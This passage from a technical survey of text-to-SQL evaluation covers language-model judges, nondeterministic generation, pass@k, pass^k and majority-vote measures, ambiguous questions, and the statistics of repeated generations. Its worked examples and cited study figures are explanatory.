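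With these estimates, the share of right queries that synthetic execution rejects falls from 16.9% to about 4%, and the share of wrong queries it accepts falls from 59.5% to about 41%. So a rejection usually means the query has a real problem, but an acceptance is much weaker evidence that the query is right.

Arif and Singh's method, STEF, uses even less information. It extracts the requested columns, calculations and filters from the question and from the SQL, compares them and produces a score from 0 to 100. The judge is not given the schema and is instructed to assume that every table and column name is valid. STEF can detect that a query has no condition for 2023 when the question is about 2023, but it can't detect that a column stores numbers as text or that the query should have used a different column.

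### Queries that call a language model

Some database systems can now call a language model from inside a query. In Google's BigQuery, the function `AI.IF` sends a prompt and a piece of data to a model and keeps the row if the answer is yes. A query can select positive reviews or photos of red cars, which ordinary SQL conditions can't do.

Comparing results works badly for queries that call a language model. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting a film's positive reviews. The reference query prompts the model to determine whether each review is positive, and it counts 9. Another query uses the prompt "Is this review positive?" and counts 11, including the same 9. The prompts mean the same thing, but the model classifies two borderline reviews differently, so the second query scores zero.

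Their solution is to split each query into two parts. One keeps the ordinary SQL and replaces the call to the model with a condition that is always true. The other contains only the call to the model. The program runs both parts and the full query, and a judge then rates the ordinary logic and the prompt separately.

They tested this with questions from SemBench, a benchmark with text, images and audio, and checked the model's queries by hand. The percentages they report for BigQuery imply a sample of just 36 queries, 25 valid and 11 wrong:

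| Method | Valid queries accepted (of 25) | Wrong queries rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 9 | 10 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver, Miniature & Mull | 17 | 11 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver, Explain & Compare | 19 | 10 |
| Split query with a judge | 25 | 10 |

Execution accuracy marked only 36% of the 25 valid queries as correct. With so small a sample, the true rate could be from about 20% to 55%, but even the top of that range would be poor. On ThalamusDB, a research system, it marked 3 of 12 valid queries as correct.

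Miniature & Mull caught a missing DISTINCT in a query that had passed on execution accuracy because the test data contained no duplicates. Miniature & Mull's overall accuracy fell from 77.8% to 66.7% when the researchers also gave it the real results. Kim and colleagues had also found that a judge can do worse when given matching results.

The judge checks only whether the query prompts the model with the right question about each review. People would have to read and label the reviews to find out whether 9 or 11 is closer to the real number of positive reviews.

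### When the judge changes

Switching to a new judge model can change every score on a leaderboard even if the systems being scored stay the same. On the same 585 queries, ROSE's kappa was 80.43% with o3, 69.68% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.49% with DeepSeek-R1. FLEX's kappa varied more, from 56.70% with o3 to 29.09% with DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues warn that companies can also alter or withdraw a model without notice.

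Pei and colleagues respond by labeling every score with the judge's name and release month. They replace the judge only if a candidate does better on all four of their measures of agreement with the experts, and older scores keep their labels. Researchers who want to compare systems scored by different judges still have to re-score the stored queries with the new judge. They can keep a copy of an open model, which avoids the risk of withdrawal, but the open models in these tests agreed less well with experts than the best closed ones.

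The same judge can also give a different verdict on another run or after a small change to the prompt, as Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in the Microsoft study *Taming SQL Complexity*. They run the judge several times to make its verdict more stable. Repeated runs won't correct a judge that consistently misunderstands a question.

### Mistakes that the judge shares with the model

If the judge and the model that wrote the query have learned the same misconception, the judge will approve the mistake. For example, both might treat 1 as the code for a completed order when the database uses 2. Running the judge in a separate conversation, where it doesn't see how the model arrived at its query, prevents a bias toward defending that earlier reasoning, but it doesn't give the judge the correct code.

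Google's results allow a rough test of how far different checks make the same mistakes. The three checks accept 77.5%, 65.8% and 59.5% of the queries labeled wrong. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept

$$0.775 \times 0.658 \times 0.595 \approx 30\%$$

of those queries. They actually accept 36.4%. Some of the excess may come from shared blind spots, since all three use Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some of it comes from right queries with a wrong label, which every check should accept. So the overlap is modest, and combining checks does help even when they use the same model.

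Evidence from outside the model helps more. The Refuter uses a human-written reference, and synthetic execution gets part of its evidence from a database program that runs the query. Using a judge from a different company is also sensible, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

### What judging costs

Judging a benchmark with a language model costs little. On BIRD, ROSE with o3 cost about 0.7 cents per query, so judging a system's answers to all 1,534 development questions would cost about $11. It took about 22 seconds per query, compared with about one second for execution accuracy. FLEX with GPT-4o judged a full set of answers to the same questions for about $6 in under 20 minutes, while human volunteers needed two hours for 200 queries.

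Time and computation matter more in training, where a program may have to score millions of queries, and in live systems, where somebody is waiting. Google's combined checks need at least four calls to the model and take more than 90 seconds.

### Calibrating against human labels

The best protection against a lenient or outdated judge is to have people label a random sample of its verdicts. The sample should include queries that the judge passed and queries that it failed. If the judge passes a share $w$ of all queries, and people find that a share $a$ of the passed queries and a share $b$ of the failed ones are right, the corrected accuracy is

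$$\hat{t} = w\,a + (1-w)\,b.$$

Suppose a judge passes 400 of 500 queries, for a score of 80%. People check 100 of the passed queries and find 90 right, then check 50 of the failed ones and find 10 right. The corrected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. Using the 150 labels removes the judge's bias but introduces some random error, so this estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

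Each system needs its own sample, because a judge can wrongly accept more queries from one system than from another. GPT-5's two scores differ by 33 points, or about 160 questions. Checking 100 of the queries that ROSE accepted despite a different result would show fairly precisely how much of that gap came from correct queries.

Human labels also have limits. Before their discussion, Kim and colleagues' three experts scored 79.32 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. When experts disagree about a query, reporting it as disputed is better than dropping it, because a judge's leniency matters most on such queries.

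## What repeated generations measure

A language model can write a different query each time it gets the same question, so its score on a single attempt depends partly on chance. Some researchers therefore generate many queries per question and count how many pass.

### Why the query changes

A model writes a query one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the program running it converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

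$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose the model has reached the sorting line of the top-customer query and only `SUM` and `COUNT` are plausible, with odds of 11 to 7 at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures favor the likelier token more strongly:

| Temperature | `SUM` | `COUNT` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
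| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula no longer works, so the program takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. This should give the same query every time, but often it doesn't.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions therefore affects the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the computer starts from the left, and as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero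 and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same, then 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds with the fixed order instead of 26.

Larger batches don't always cause more changes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small model's output changed at the 58th token when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together, but not when it processed 32 or 128. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding can change the output only where the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores. In a query, those tokens could be `SUM` and `COUNT`, and every later token depends on which one is chosen.

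Repeated text-to-SQL runs at temperature zero can differ slightly or substantially. *From Test-Time Scaling to Reusable Memory* (2026) repeated 12 runs with identical settings on different days or machines. Between 1.5% and 2.4% of individual answers flipped, and accuracy changed by a median of 0.65 percentage points and a maximum of 1.74. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), an agent attempted the same 401 tasks twice, with accuracies of 60.3% and 57.9%. The result changed on 94 tasks, of which 52 were correct only in the higher-scoring run and 42 only in the other. The runs also differed by one fix to a validation step, which may explain some of the changes. An agent takes many steps per task, which gives a small difference more chances to grow.

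So two runs can have nearly the same overall score and still disagree on almost a quarter of the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero isn't always possible. The same paper tested frontier models whose temperature could not be fixed.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 100 times on each of 127 questions, 83 of them from BIRD's financial database and the rest from two companies. For each question, they calculated the share of runs that received the more common mark, right or wrong. This share averaged 95.3% on the BIRD questions and 84.1% and 93.5% on the two companies' questions. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a question that the model gets wrong all 100 times scores 100%.

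They also found that a right answer in one run had little effect on the chance of a right answer in the next. The correlation between successive runs was within 0.04 of zero on all three sets of questions. This supports treating generations as independent draws, which the usual formulas require.

### Four ways to summarize the marks

Suppose a model generates $n$ queries for a question and $c$ of them pass. The mean success rate is $c/n$. The two other common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ pass, where $k$ is at most $n$.

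To estimate both, imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ generations at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws. Of these, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only passes, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 7 of 10 generations pass and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible draws. One contains only failures and 35 contain only passes. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 1/120 = 0.992, and pass^3 is 35/120 = 0.292.

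Treating 0.7 as the true success rate and cubing it gives 0.343 for pass^3, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because 0.7 is only an estimate. For example, if a question has a true success rate of 0.5, its true pass^2 is 0.25. With two generated queries, the number of passes is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1, which averages 0.375. The formula above gives 0, 0 or 1, which averages exactly 0.25. For pass@k, treating the observed rate as the true rate gives a result that is too low on average.

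The fourth measure is the accuracy of a majority vote. The system runs all its queries, groups them by result and submits one from the largest group. It never sees the reference answer. The four measures suit different situations:

| Measure | 7 passes in 10, $k = 3$ | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.70 | A user asks once and takes the answer |
| pass@3 | 0.992 | An analyst can check three queries and choose a right one |
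| pass^3 | 0.292 | A report asks the same question on three days and must be right each time |
| Majority vote of 3 | 0.82 or 0.88 | The system has to choose a query by itself |

The vote's accuracy has two values because it also depends on what the wrong queries return. If the three wrong queries return the same table, two of them can outvote a correct one. If they return three different tables, a correct query drawn with two wrong ones ties with them and has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

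This matters more when correct queries are in the minority. If 4 of 10 queries are correct, a vote over all ten succeeds when the six wrong queries return six different tables and fails when they all return the same one. *GradeSQL* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score each candidate query and submitted the highest-scoring one, which can select a correct query even when few generations agree on it. This beat majority voting by up to 2.91 points on BIRD and 0.93 on Spider. However, the researchers labeled the training examples by result matching, so the scoring model can learn to give high scores to false passes.

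A benchmark's score on any of these measures is the average over its questions, and two models with the same mean can behave very differently. Say model A has a success rate of 50% on every question, while model B always gets half of the questions right and never the other half:

| | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A would be more useful to an analyst who reads several queries before using one. Model B is safer for an automatic report if the developers know which questions it can answer. Taking a vote among B's generations wouldn't help, since they are either all right or all wrong for a given question.

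### How many attempts turn luck into a pass

Pass@k counts a question as solved if a single generation passes, so it magnifies false passes. Suppose a model never writes a correct query for some question, but each of its wrong queries has a 5% chance of returning the right result by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one pass in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.95^k$:

| Attempts | Chance that the question counts as solved |
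|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 128 | 99.9% |

The mean success rate would stay at 5% however many queries the model wrote.

Real false passes are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat the same wrong query. In the extreme case, the model writes the same wrong query every time it is given a particular question, and that query passes by chance on one question in 20. Pass@16 and pass^16 are then both 5%. Results on actual benchmarks fall between this case and the table, and they are closer to the table when the model's wrong queries are more varied.

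Pass^k magnifies false fails in the same way. If a model always writes correct queries but 5% of them fail by chance, for example because two customers tie and the database returns the one that isn't in the reference answer, its pass^16 is only 44%.

### Different queries among the correct answers

A model that passes ten times out of ten may have written the same query each time or several different ones. To count the different queries, *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write ten queries for each of Spider's 1,034 development questions. It converted every query to a standard form, which removes differences in spacing, table aliases and the order of conditions, and treated queries with the same form as one structure.

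GPT-5-mini's ten queries for each question had an average of 1.91 different structures, or 1.38 when counting only the queries that passed. On 35.1% of the questions, at least eight of the ten queries passed and they had more than one structure. All seven models had some questions like this. The averages are slightly too low because a question with no usable query counts as zero structures.

One example asks for the number of singers from each country:

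```sql
SELECT country, COUNT(*) FROM singer GROUP BY country;

SELECT country, COUNT(singer_id) FROM singer GROUP BY country;
```

These two queries always return the same answer if every singer has an ID. Another question is which car model has the lowest horsepower. Some queries sort the cars by horsepower and keep the first, while others find the lowest horsepower and return every car that has it, so their answers differ when two cars tie for the lowest. Both differences count as a new structure, but only the second difference is likely to change an answer.

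Variety among passing queries therefore shows evaluators where to look for mistakes, though it doesn't prove there are any. They already have the queries, so they can run one of each structure on a few more databases. If the results differ on any database, the queries don't all mean the same thing, even though the benchmark marked them all correct.

Zhou and colleagues also reworded 200 of the questions without changing their meaning. The most common structure changed under at least one rewording on 180 of them for GPT-5-mini and on 39 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When two structures are about equally common, a second batch of ten queries from the same wording can put the other one first, and the study has only one batch per wording. Still, people phrase the same question differently, so a high pass^k on one wording doesn't guarantee steady answers for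 a group of users.

### What training does to 128 generations

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write queries that earned a reward, which can make other correct queries less likely. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, measured this effect with 128 generations per question at a temperature of 1. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, on 5,000 BIRD questions with five methods.

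On BIRD's development questions, the untrained model had a mean success rate of 25.3% per attempt. All five training methods raised it to between 52% and 56%. But three of them, including the widely used GRPO, lowered pass@128, the share of questions with at least one correct query in 128 attempts, from 73.6% to between 67% and 69%.

If a model rarely solves a question, training can sharply lower its pass@128 on that question while barely changing its mean accuracy. For example, a model that solves a question in 2% of its attempts has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%, of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training reduces the 2% to zero, mean accuracy on the question falls by only two percentage points, but pass@128 falls by about 92.

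The paper's own method, EliteReplay, is meant to keep the model able to generate the rare queries. Before training, it uses the model to search for correct queries that solve the same question in different ways, such as with a join or a nested query. It stores at most one query of each kind per question. During training, 5% of the objective rewards the model for keeping the stored queries likely.

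Moussa and colleagues then counted the different strategies among the correct queries in 128 generations. They describe a strategy by features of the query such as joins, nested queries and sorting with a limit:

| Training method | pass@128 on BIRD | Correct strategies per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL, which gives hard questions more weight | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

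The last two methods are about equal on pass@128, but EliteReplay's model wrote almost 50% more correct strategies. It also kept 62% of the untrained model's strategies, compared with 34% to 39% for the other methods.

In these figures, a query counts as correct if it returned the reference answer on one database. A wrong query can do that by luck, and this is more likely to happen at least once in 128 attempts. A question that the untrained model solves 2% of the time looks the same as one on which 2% of its wrong queries pass by accident. The untrained model fails more often than the trained ones, so luck may account for more of its 73.6%.

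The strategy counts have the same weakness, since a wrong query that passes can count as an additional strategy. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the least common element in non-carcinogenic molecules. Two of the three sample queries count atoms. The third first joins the atoms to a table of chemical bonds, so it counts each atom once for every bond it has. It gave the right element only because of the data in that database. EliteReplay may preserve such queries, because its stored collection accepts any query that returns the reference answer. Nobody has checked how many of the 9.1 strategies would pass a test on other databases.

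### When the generations follow two readings

Different generations can also follow different readings of a question. Suppose a model writes 20 queries for "Who is our top customer?" on D2:

| Query | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up spending | 11 | Ben |
| Counts orders | 7 | Ana |
| Wrong | 2 | An order number; an error |

The same 20 queries from the model have a mean success rate of 55% (11/20) if the reference adds up spending and 35% (7/20) if it counts orders. If the benchmark accepts both, the rate is 90% (18/20).

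The other measures also change with the reference. The next table takes 55%, 35% and 10% as the true probabilities of the three kinds of query:

| Accepted reference | Mean | pass@5 | pass^5 | Vote over very many generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 55% | 98% | 5% | 100% |
| Order count | 35% | 88% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Both | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 100% |

Ambiguity barely lowers pass@5, because five attempts usually include a query for whichever reading the annotator chose. With only one reference query, pass^5 makes the model look very unreliable, even though 90% of its queries are sensible.

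Majority voting moves the pass rate toward 100% or 0%, depending on the reference. With the spending reference, a single generation passes 55% of the time, a vote of three 61%, a vote of 25 about 86%, and a vote of 100 about 98%. With the order-count reference, the corresponding rates are 35%, 32%, 14% and 2%. A larger vote makes the system more likely to submit the model's most common reading, but it provides no information about what the shop's owner meant.

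On a benchmark with many ambiguous questions, the gain from voting therefore depends on how often the model's most common reading matches the annotator's. If they match on half of these questions and the splits look like this one, voting raises accuracy to 100% on that half and lowers it to 0% on the rest. Average accuracy on these questions rises from 45% to 50%, but the owner whose reading is outvoted now almost never gets the right answer.

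### Using the groups to find ambiguous questions

Grouping the generations by result is useful even without a vote, because it reveals disagreement without a reference query. If 11 queries return Ben and 7 return Ana, the question is worth checking. Anavi and colleagues suggest treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain or that the question is ambiguous and needs a follow-up question to the user.

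The groups alone don't show which of the two it is. For example, the question of how many customers have placed an order has one right answer on D2, which is 3. Suppose 11 generations return 3, while 7 omit DISTINCT and return 4. The group sizes are again 11 and 7, but the smaller group is wrong. Someone has to read a query from each group and decide whether it follows a reasonable reading of the question.

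A group can also contain both queries that follow one reading of the question and queries that are wrong. If the two wrong queries in the top-customer example had totaled spending by name, they would have returned Ana and joined the group of 7 that count orders. The score with the order-count reference would then rise from 35% to 45%.

Agreement can be just as misleading. On D1 both readings return Ana, so 18 of the 20 queries would fall into a single group and the question would wrongly look clear. The same can happen on any database if the model generates queries for one reading much more often than for the other. Evaluators should run the queries on a database like D2 or D3, and treat a single large group as weak evidence that a question has only one meaning.

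### The chance of getting both readings

If a system shows its user several answers to an ambiguous question, it matters whether they cover both readings. Both@k is the probability that $k$ generations include at least one correct query for each reading.

Let a single generation follow the first reading with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$. The $k$ generations all miss the first reading with probability $(1-a)^k$ and all miss the second with probability $(1-b)^k$. Adding these counts the cases that miss both readings twice, so one copy of $(1-a-b)^k$ has to come off again. What remains after subtracting the total from 1 is

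$$\text{Both@}k = 1 - (1-a)^k - (1-b)^k + (1-a-b)^k.$$

For the top-customer question, $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.35$. With five generations,

$$\text{Both@}5 = 1 - 0.45^5 - 0.65^5 + 0.10^5 \approx 0.87.$$

Five generations omit the spending query less than 2% of the time but omit the order-count query almost 12% of the time, so the order-count reading limits the result.

When the probabilities are unknown, the same argument works with counts. If $A$ of the $n$ generations follow the first reading and $B$ the second, the unbiased estimate is

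$$\text{Both@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-A}{k} + \binom{n-B}{k} - \binom{n-A-B}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With $n = 20$, $A = 11$ and $B = 7$, this gives 0.91 for five generations. It differs from 0.87 because, as with pass@k, the first calculation treats the observed shares as exact.

The two readings must return different results on the test database. On D1, both references return Ana, so a program that compares only results would report that the model had found both readings even if it had written only one query that returns Ana.

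Moussa and colleagues measured Both@k on 500 questions from AmbiQT, a benchmark that supplies two readings for each question. These are the results with 128 generations:

| Model | Both@128 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.0% |
| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best of the other three methods | 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |

GRPO roughly doubled the model's mean success rate on BIRD but removed most of its ability to produce both readings. This fits GRPO's training, in which each BIRD question has one reference and a query that follows another reading usually gets no reward. EliteReplay preserved more of this ability but still left it ten points below its level before training.

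Even the untrained model's 37.0% is far below the 87% that the shop example reaches with only five generations. The model's Both@k was 2.3% with two generations and 16.3% with 16, so on most questions at least one reading must be very rare. Finding it by drawing more queries takes a lot of computation. Prompting a model directly for a second reading, as AIR does, makes more sense when a user is waiting.

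### One generation against a 16-way vote

Zhu, Choi and colleagues compared one greedy query with a majority vote for ReViSQL-K2.6, the model they trained from Kimi-K2.6. For the vote, they generated 16 queries at a temperature of 1. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores. The test used the 498 Mini-Dev questions in two corrected versions:

| What the correction covers | One greedy query | Vote of 16 | Gain in questions |
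|---|---|---|---|
| Reference queries only | 91.4% | 93.0% | About 8 |
| Questions, notes and reference queries | 93.8% | 94.2% | About 2 |

The comparison changes both the temperature and the use of voting, because the single query is generated at temperature 0 and the 16 queries in the vote are generated at temperature 1. Comparing the vote's success rate with the mean success rate of single queries at temperature 1 would show how much voting adds.

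Voting is expensive for what it gains here. According to Zhu and colleagues' announcement of the model, the vote costs $0.56 per question. One greedy query costs about $0.035. Over 498 questions, voting costs about $260 more and gets eight more answers right, or about $33 for each extra right answer. That could be worth paying when the answer is going into a company's accounts, but hardly for a quick look at last week's sales.

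Extra votes also can't make up for a weaker model. ReViSQL-K2.6 scored higher with four votes than GPT-5.2 and four other models trained for text-to-SQL did with 32.

Zhu, Choi and colleagues call the 93.0% human-level because the human score on BIRD is 92.96%. On 498 questions, the difference is less than one question. But the model was scored against corrected references, while the human score comes from BIRD's original test set, where wrong references could have lowered it.

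Zhu, Choi and colleagues also examined the questions on which the vote still failed. They took the most common wrong query for each, which gave 64 cases across the two versions:

| Cause, as they judged it | References corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The query follows another reasonable reading | 24 | 20 |
| The query is wrong | 10 | 10 |

In one question, "Fresno schools" can mean schools in the city of Fresno or in Fresno County. Another question asks about "single-bonded molecules". The reference query returns any molecule with at least one single bond, while the model's query returns only molecules whose bonds are all single. Of the 20 queries that were really wrong, 12 left out a condition that the data required, such as one excluding rows for school districts from a list of schools.

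Zhu, Choi and colleagues conclude that voting mainly makes up for ambiguity, because it helped more on the version with the original wording. The difference of only about six questions is weak evidence for this. In the 24 ambiguous failures, the model's most common reading of the question differed from the annotator's, so a larger vote would mostly have returned the same answer.

If the benchmark accepted all of those readings, the model would score about 98% on either version. That figure is probably too high, because two of the researchers judged their own model's queries with the queries in front of them.

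## How many generations each question needs

A team with 500 test questions can generate one query per question or a hundred per question. The right number depends on what the team wants to find out, because extra queries make some estimates much more precise and hardly improve others.

### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions and the model writes $k$ queries for each. A query for question $i$ passes with probability $p_i$. Over all questions of this kind, these probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The score is the share of the $nk$ queries that pass, and it varies for two reasons.

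One source of variance is chance in the generations. A single generation's mark on question $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Since the average of $p_i^2$ is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, the average of this variance over the questions is $w = \mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2$. Averaging the marks from $k$ generations per question reduces it to $w/k$.

The other is the choice of questions. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy ones, its score is too high however often the model answers them. This adds $\sigma^2$ per question, whatever the value of $k$. Averaging over $n$ questions divides both parts by $n$, which gives the formula that Zhang, Cai and Chen prove in *Beyond the Singular* (2025):

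$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Take 500 questions, a mean success rate of 0.70 and a $\sigma^2$ of 0.15. Then $w$ is 0.70 − 0.49 − 0.15 = 0.06. The square root of the variance is the standard error, here in percentage points:

| Generations per question | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for these 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.10 |
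| 2 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.74 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 1.73 | 0 |

The middle column uses the whole formula. It supports claims such as "this model answers about 70% of questions like these", which a bank needs to estimate how the model will do on next month's questions. The right-hand column uses only the first term, because the questions stay the same. It supports claims such as "this model's average score on these 500 questions is 70%", which is enough for a developer checking whether a software update changed the score on a fixed test. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so with five generations it is ±3.5 points for the bank and ±1 point for the developer.

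Both columns are calculated as if each question's success rate were independent of the others'. BIRD's 1,534 development questions come from only 11 databases, so a model that misreads one database may fail many questions about it. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, therefore computed intervals by resampling whole databases. The 32-billion-parameter version of an open model scored 2.9 points higher than the 14-billion version, but the interval for that gap included zero.

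### Why pooling the generations is wrong

With five generations per question, it is tempting to treat the 2,500 marks as 2,500 independent results. The standard error would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{2500}} \approx 0.0092,$$

or 0.92 points. This is about half the correct figure for new questions (1.80) and almost twice the correct figure for these 500 (0.49).

If the goal is to estimate how the model would do on new questions, pooling the generations counts the same information several times. For example, if the model always passes a certain question, the second to fifth generations add no information about how it would do on other questions. If the goal is to measure how the model does on the fixed set, pooling treats differences in difficulty as random noise, although every run of the test uses the same questions.

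Zhou, Wen and colleagues found errors of this size in real data (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). Their pooled intervals were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In simulations, 95% pooled intervals contained the true mean only 60% to 72% of the time.

### How much repetition can gain

Dividing the variance at one generation by the variance at infinitely many gives the most that repetition can achieve for new questions:

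$$\frac{w+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{w}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example this is 1.4. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so more generations per question can narrow it by at most $1 - 1/\sqrt{1.4}$, or about 15%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured this limit for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming. They ran each model on each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a short one, for 15,840 runs in all. Repetition could narrow an interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, Gemini 3 Flash. The gains were small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

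Those figures exclude two models whose settings the researchers either couldn't control or changed partway through. One of them, o4-mini, would have reached about 31% with the short prompt.

The limit can be much higher on other tests. Zhang, Cai and Chen ran four open models 50 times on every question of four benchmarks, at a temperature of 0.7. Their standard errors include these:

| Model and benchmark | One greedy generation | 50 generations | Reduction |
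|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B on MuSR (reasoning) | 1.80 | 1.40 | 22% |
| Ministral 8B on MuSR | 1.82 | 0.91 | 50% |

Ministral's success rates on MuSR questions were mostly in the middle of the range, where the grade for a single generation varies most. Llama 3.1 70B's results varied less between generations, so repeating each question helped less.

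Their data also vary in a way the formula doesn't cover. The best and worst of Qwen 2.5's 50 runs on MMLU-Pro differed by 1.3 points, about what independent chance on 12,187 questions would produce. For Llama 3.1 8B the difference was 10.0 points, roughly ten times what chance would produce. Something must have affected whole runs at once, such as a change in the server or in how the program read the answers. When that can happen, five separate runs are safer than five generations requested together.

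### When new questions cost money

Adding questions reduces both parts of the variance, so it is better than adding generations per question if it takes no extra money or work. In the example, three generations on each of 500 questions give a standard error of 1.84 points for new questions. One generation on each of 1,500 questions, the same total, gives 1.18 points.

But somebody has to write and check each question. Let a new question cost $c_q$ and a generation $c_g$. A budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_q + k c_g)$ questions, so the variance is

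$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{w}{k}\right)(c_q + k\,c_g).$$

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on $k$: $\sigma^2 c_g k$, which grows, and $w c_q/k$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives Zhou, Wen and colleagues' formula for the best number of generations:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{w}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{c_q}{c_g}}.$$

Suppose a checked question costs $20 and a generation costs $0.035, the price of one greedy query from ReViSQL-K2.6. With $w/\sigma^2 = 0.4$, the formula gives $k^* \approx 15$. A budget of $10,000 then buys the following:

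| Generations per question | Questions | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 496 | 1.81 |
| 15 | 487 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 460 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 426 | 1.88 |

Anything from 5 to 50 generations per question is nearly as good as 15, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough to choose a number. On the LeetCode problems, five generations per problem was the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a generation.

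Zhou, Wen and colleagues took all their figures from Python programs generated at a temperature of 0.3. The formula also applies to SQL, but the values of $w$ and $\sigma^2$ may differ.

### Rough figures for text-to-SQL

No one seems to have published both variances for a text-to-SQL benchmark, but several papers report enough counts for an estimate. Two generations for the same question get different marks with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the share of questions on which two runs get different marks is an estimate of $2w$.

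In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, the agent's result changed on 94 of 401 tasks between two runs, so $w$ is half of 94/401, or 0.12. The agent's average score was 59%, which gives a total variance of 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.24 and leaves 0.12 for $\sigma^2$. Repeating each task could therefore narrow a confidence interval by about 28%, or less if the fix made between the two runs caused some of the changes.

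In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), a model that wrote SQL directly had three attempts at each of 38 questions. It passed 78 of the 114 attempts. The paper counts 21 questions as solid successes, and the model passed 31 at least once. If "solid" means passing all three attempts, $w$ is about 0.09 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.13.

Anavi and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They ran GPT-4.1 100 times per question, but they report how consistent the marks were and not how many questions the model got right, so the estimates below assume that it passed 70% of the time. Marks vary much less with greedy decoding. When Beskorovainyi ran Qwen2.5-Coder a second time on rented hardware, the mark changed on at least 0.2% to 2.5% of BIRD's questions, depending on the model's size and the setup.

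| Test | Estimated $w$ | Most that repetition could narrow an interval for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding on BIRD | about 0.01 or less | about 3% |
| GPT-4.1 on BIRD's financial questions | 0.02–0.04 | 6–11% |
| GPT-4.1 on one company's questions | 0.08–0.13 | 21–40% |
| Direct SQL on 38 questions | 0.09 | 22% |
| Agent on 401 tasks | 0.12 | 28% |

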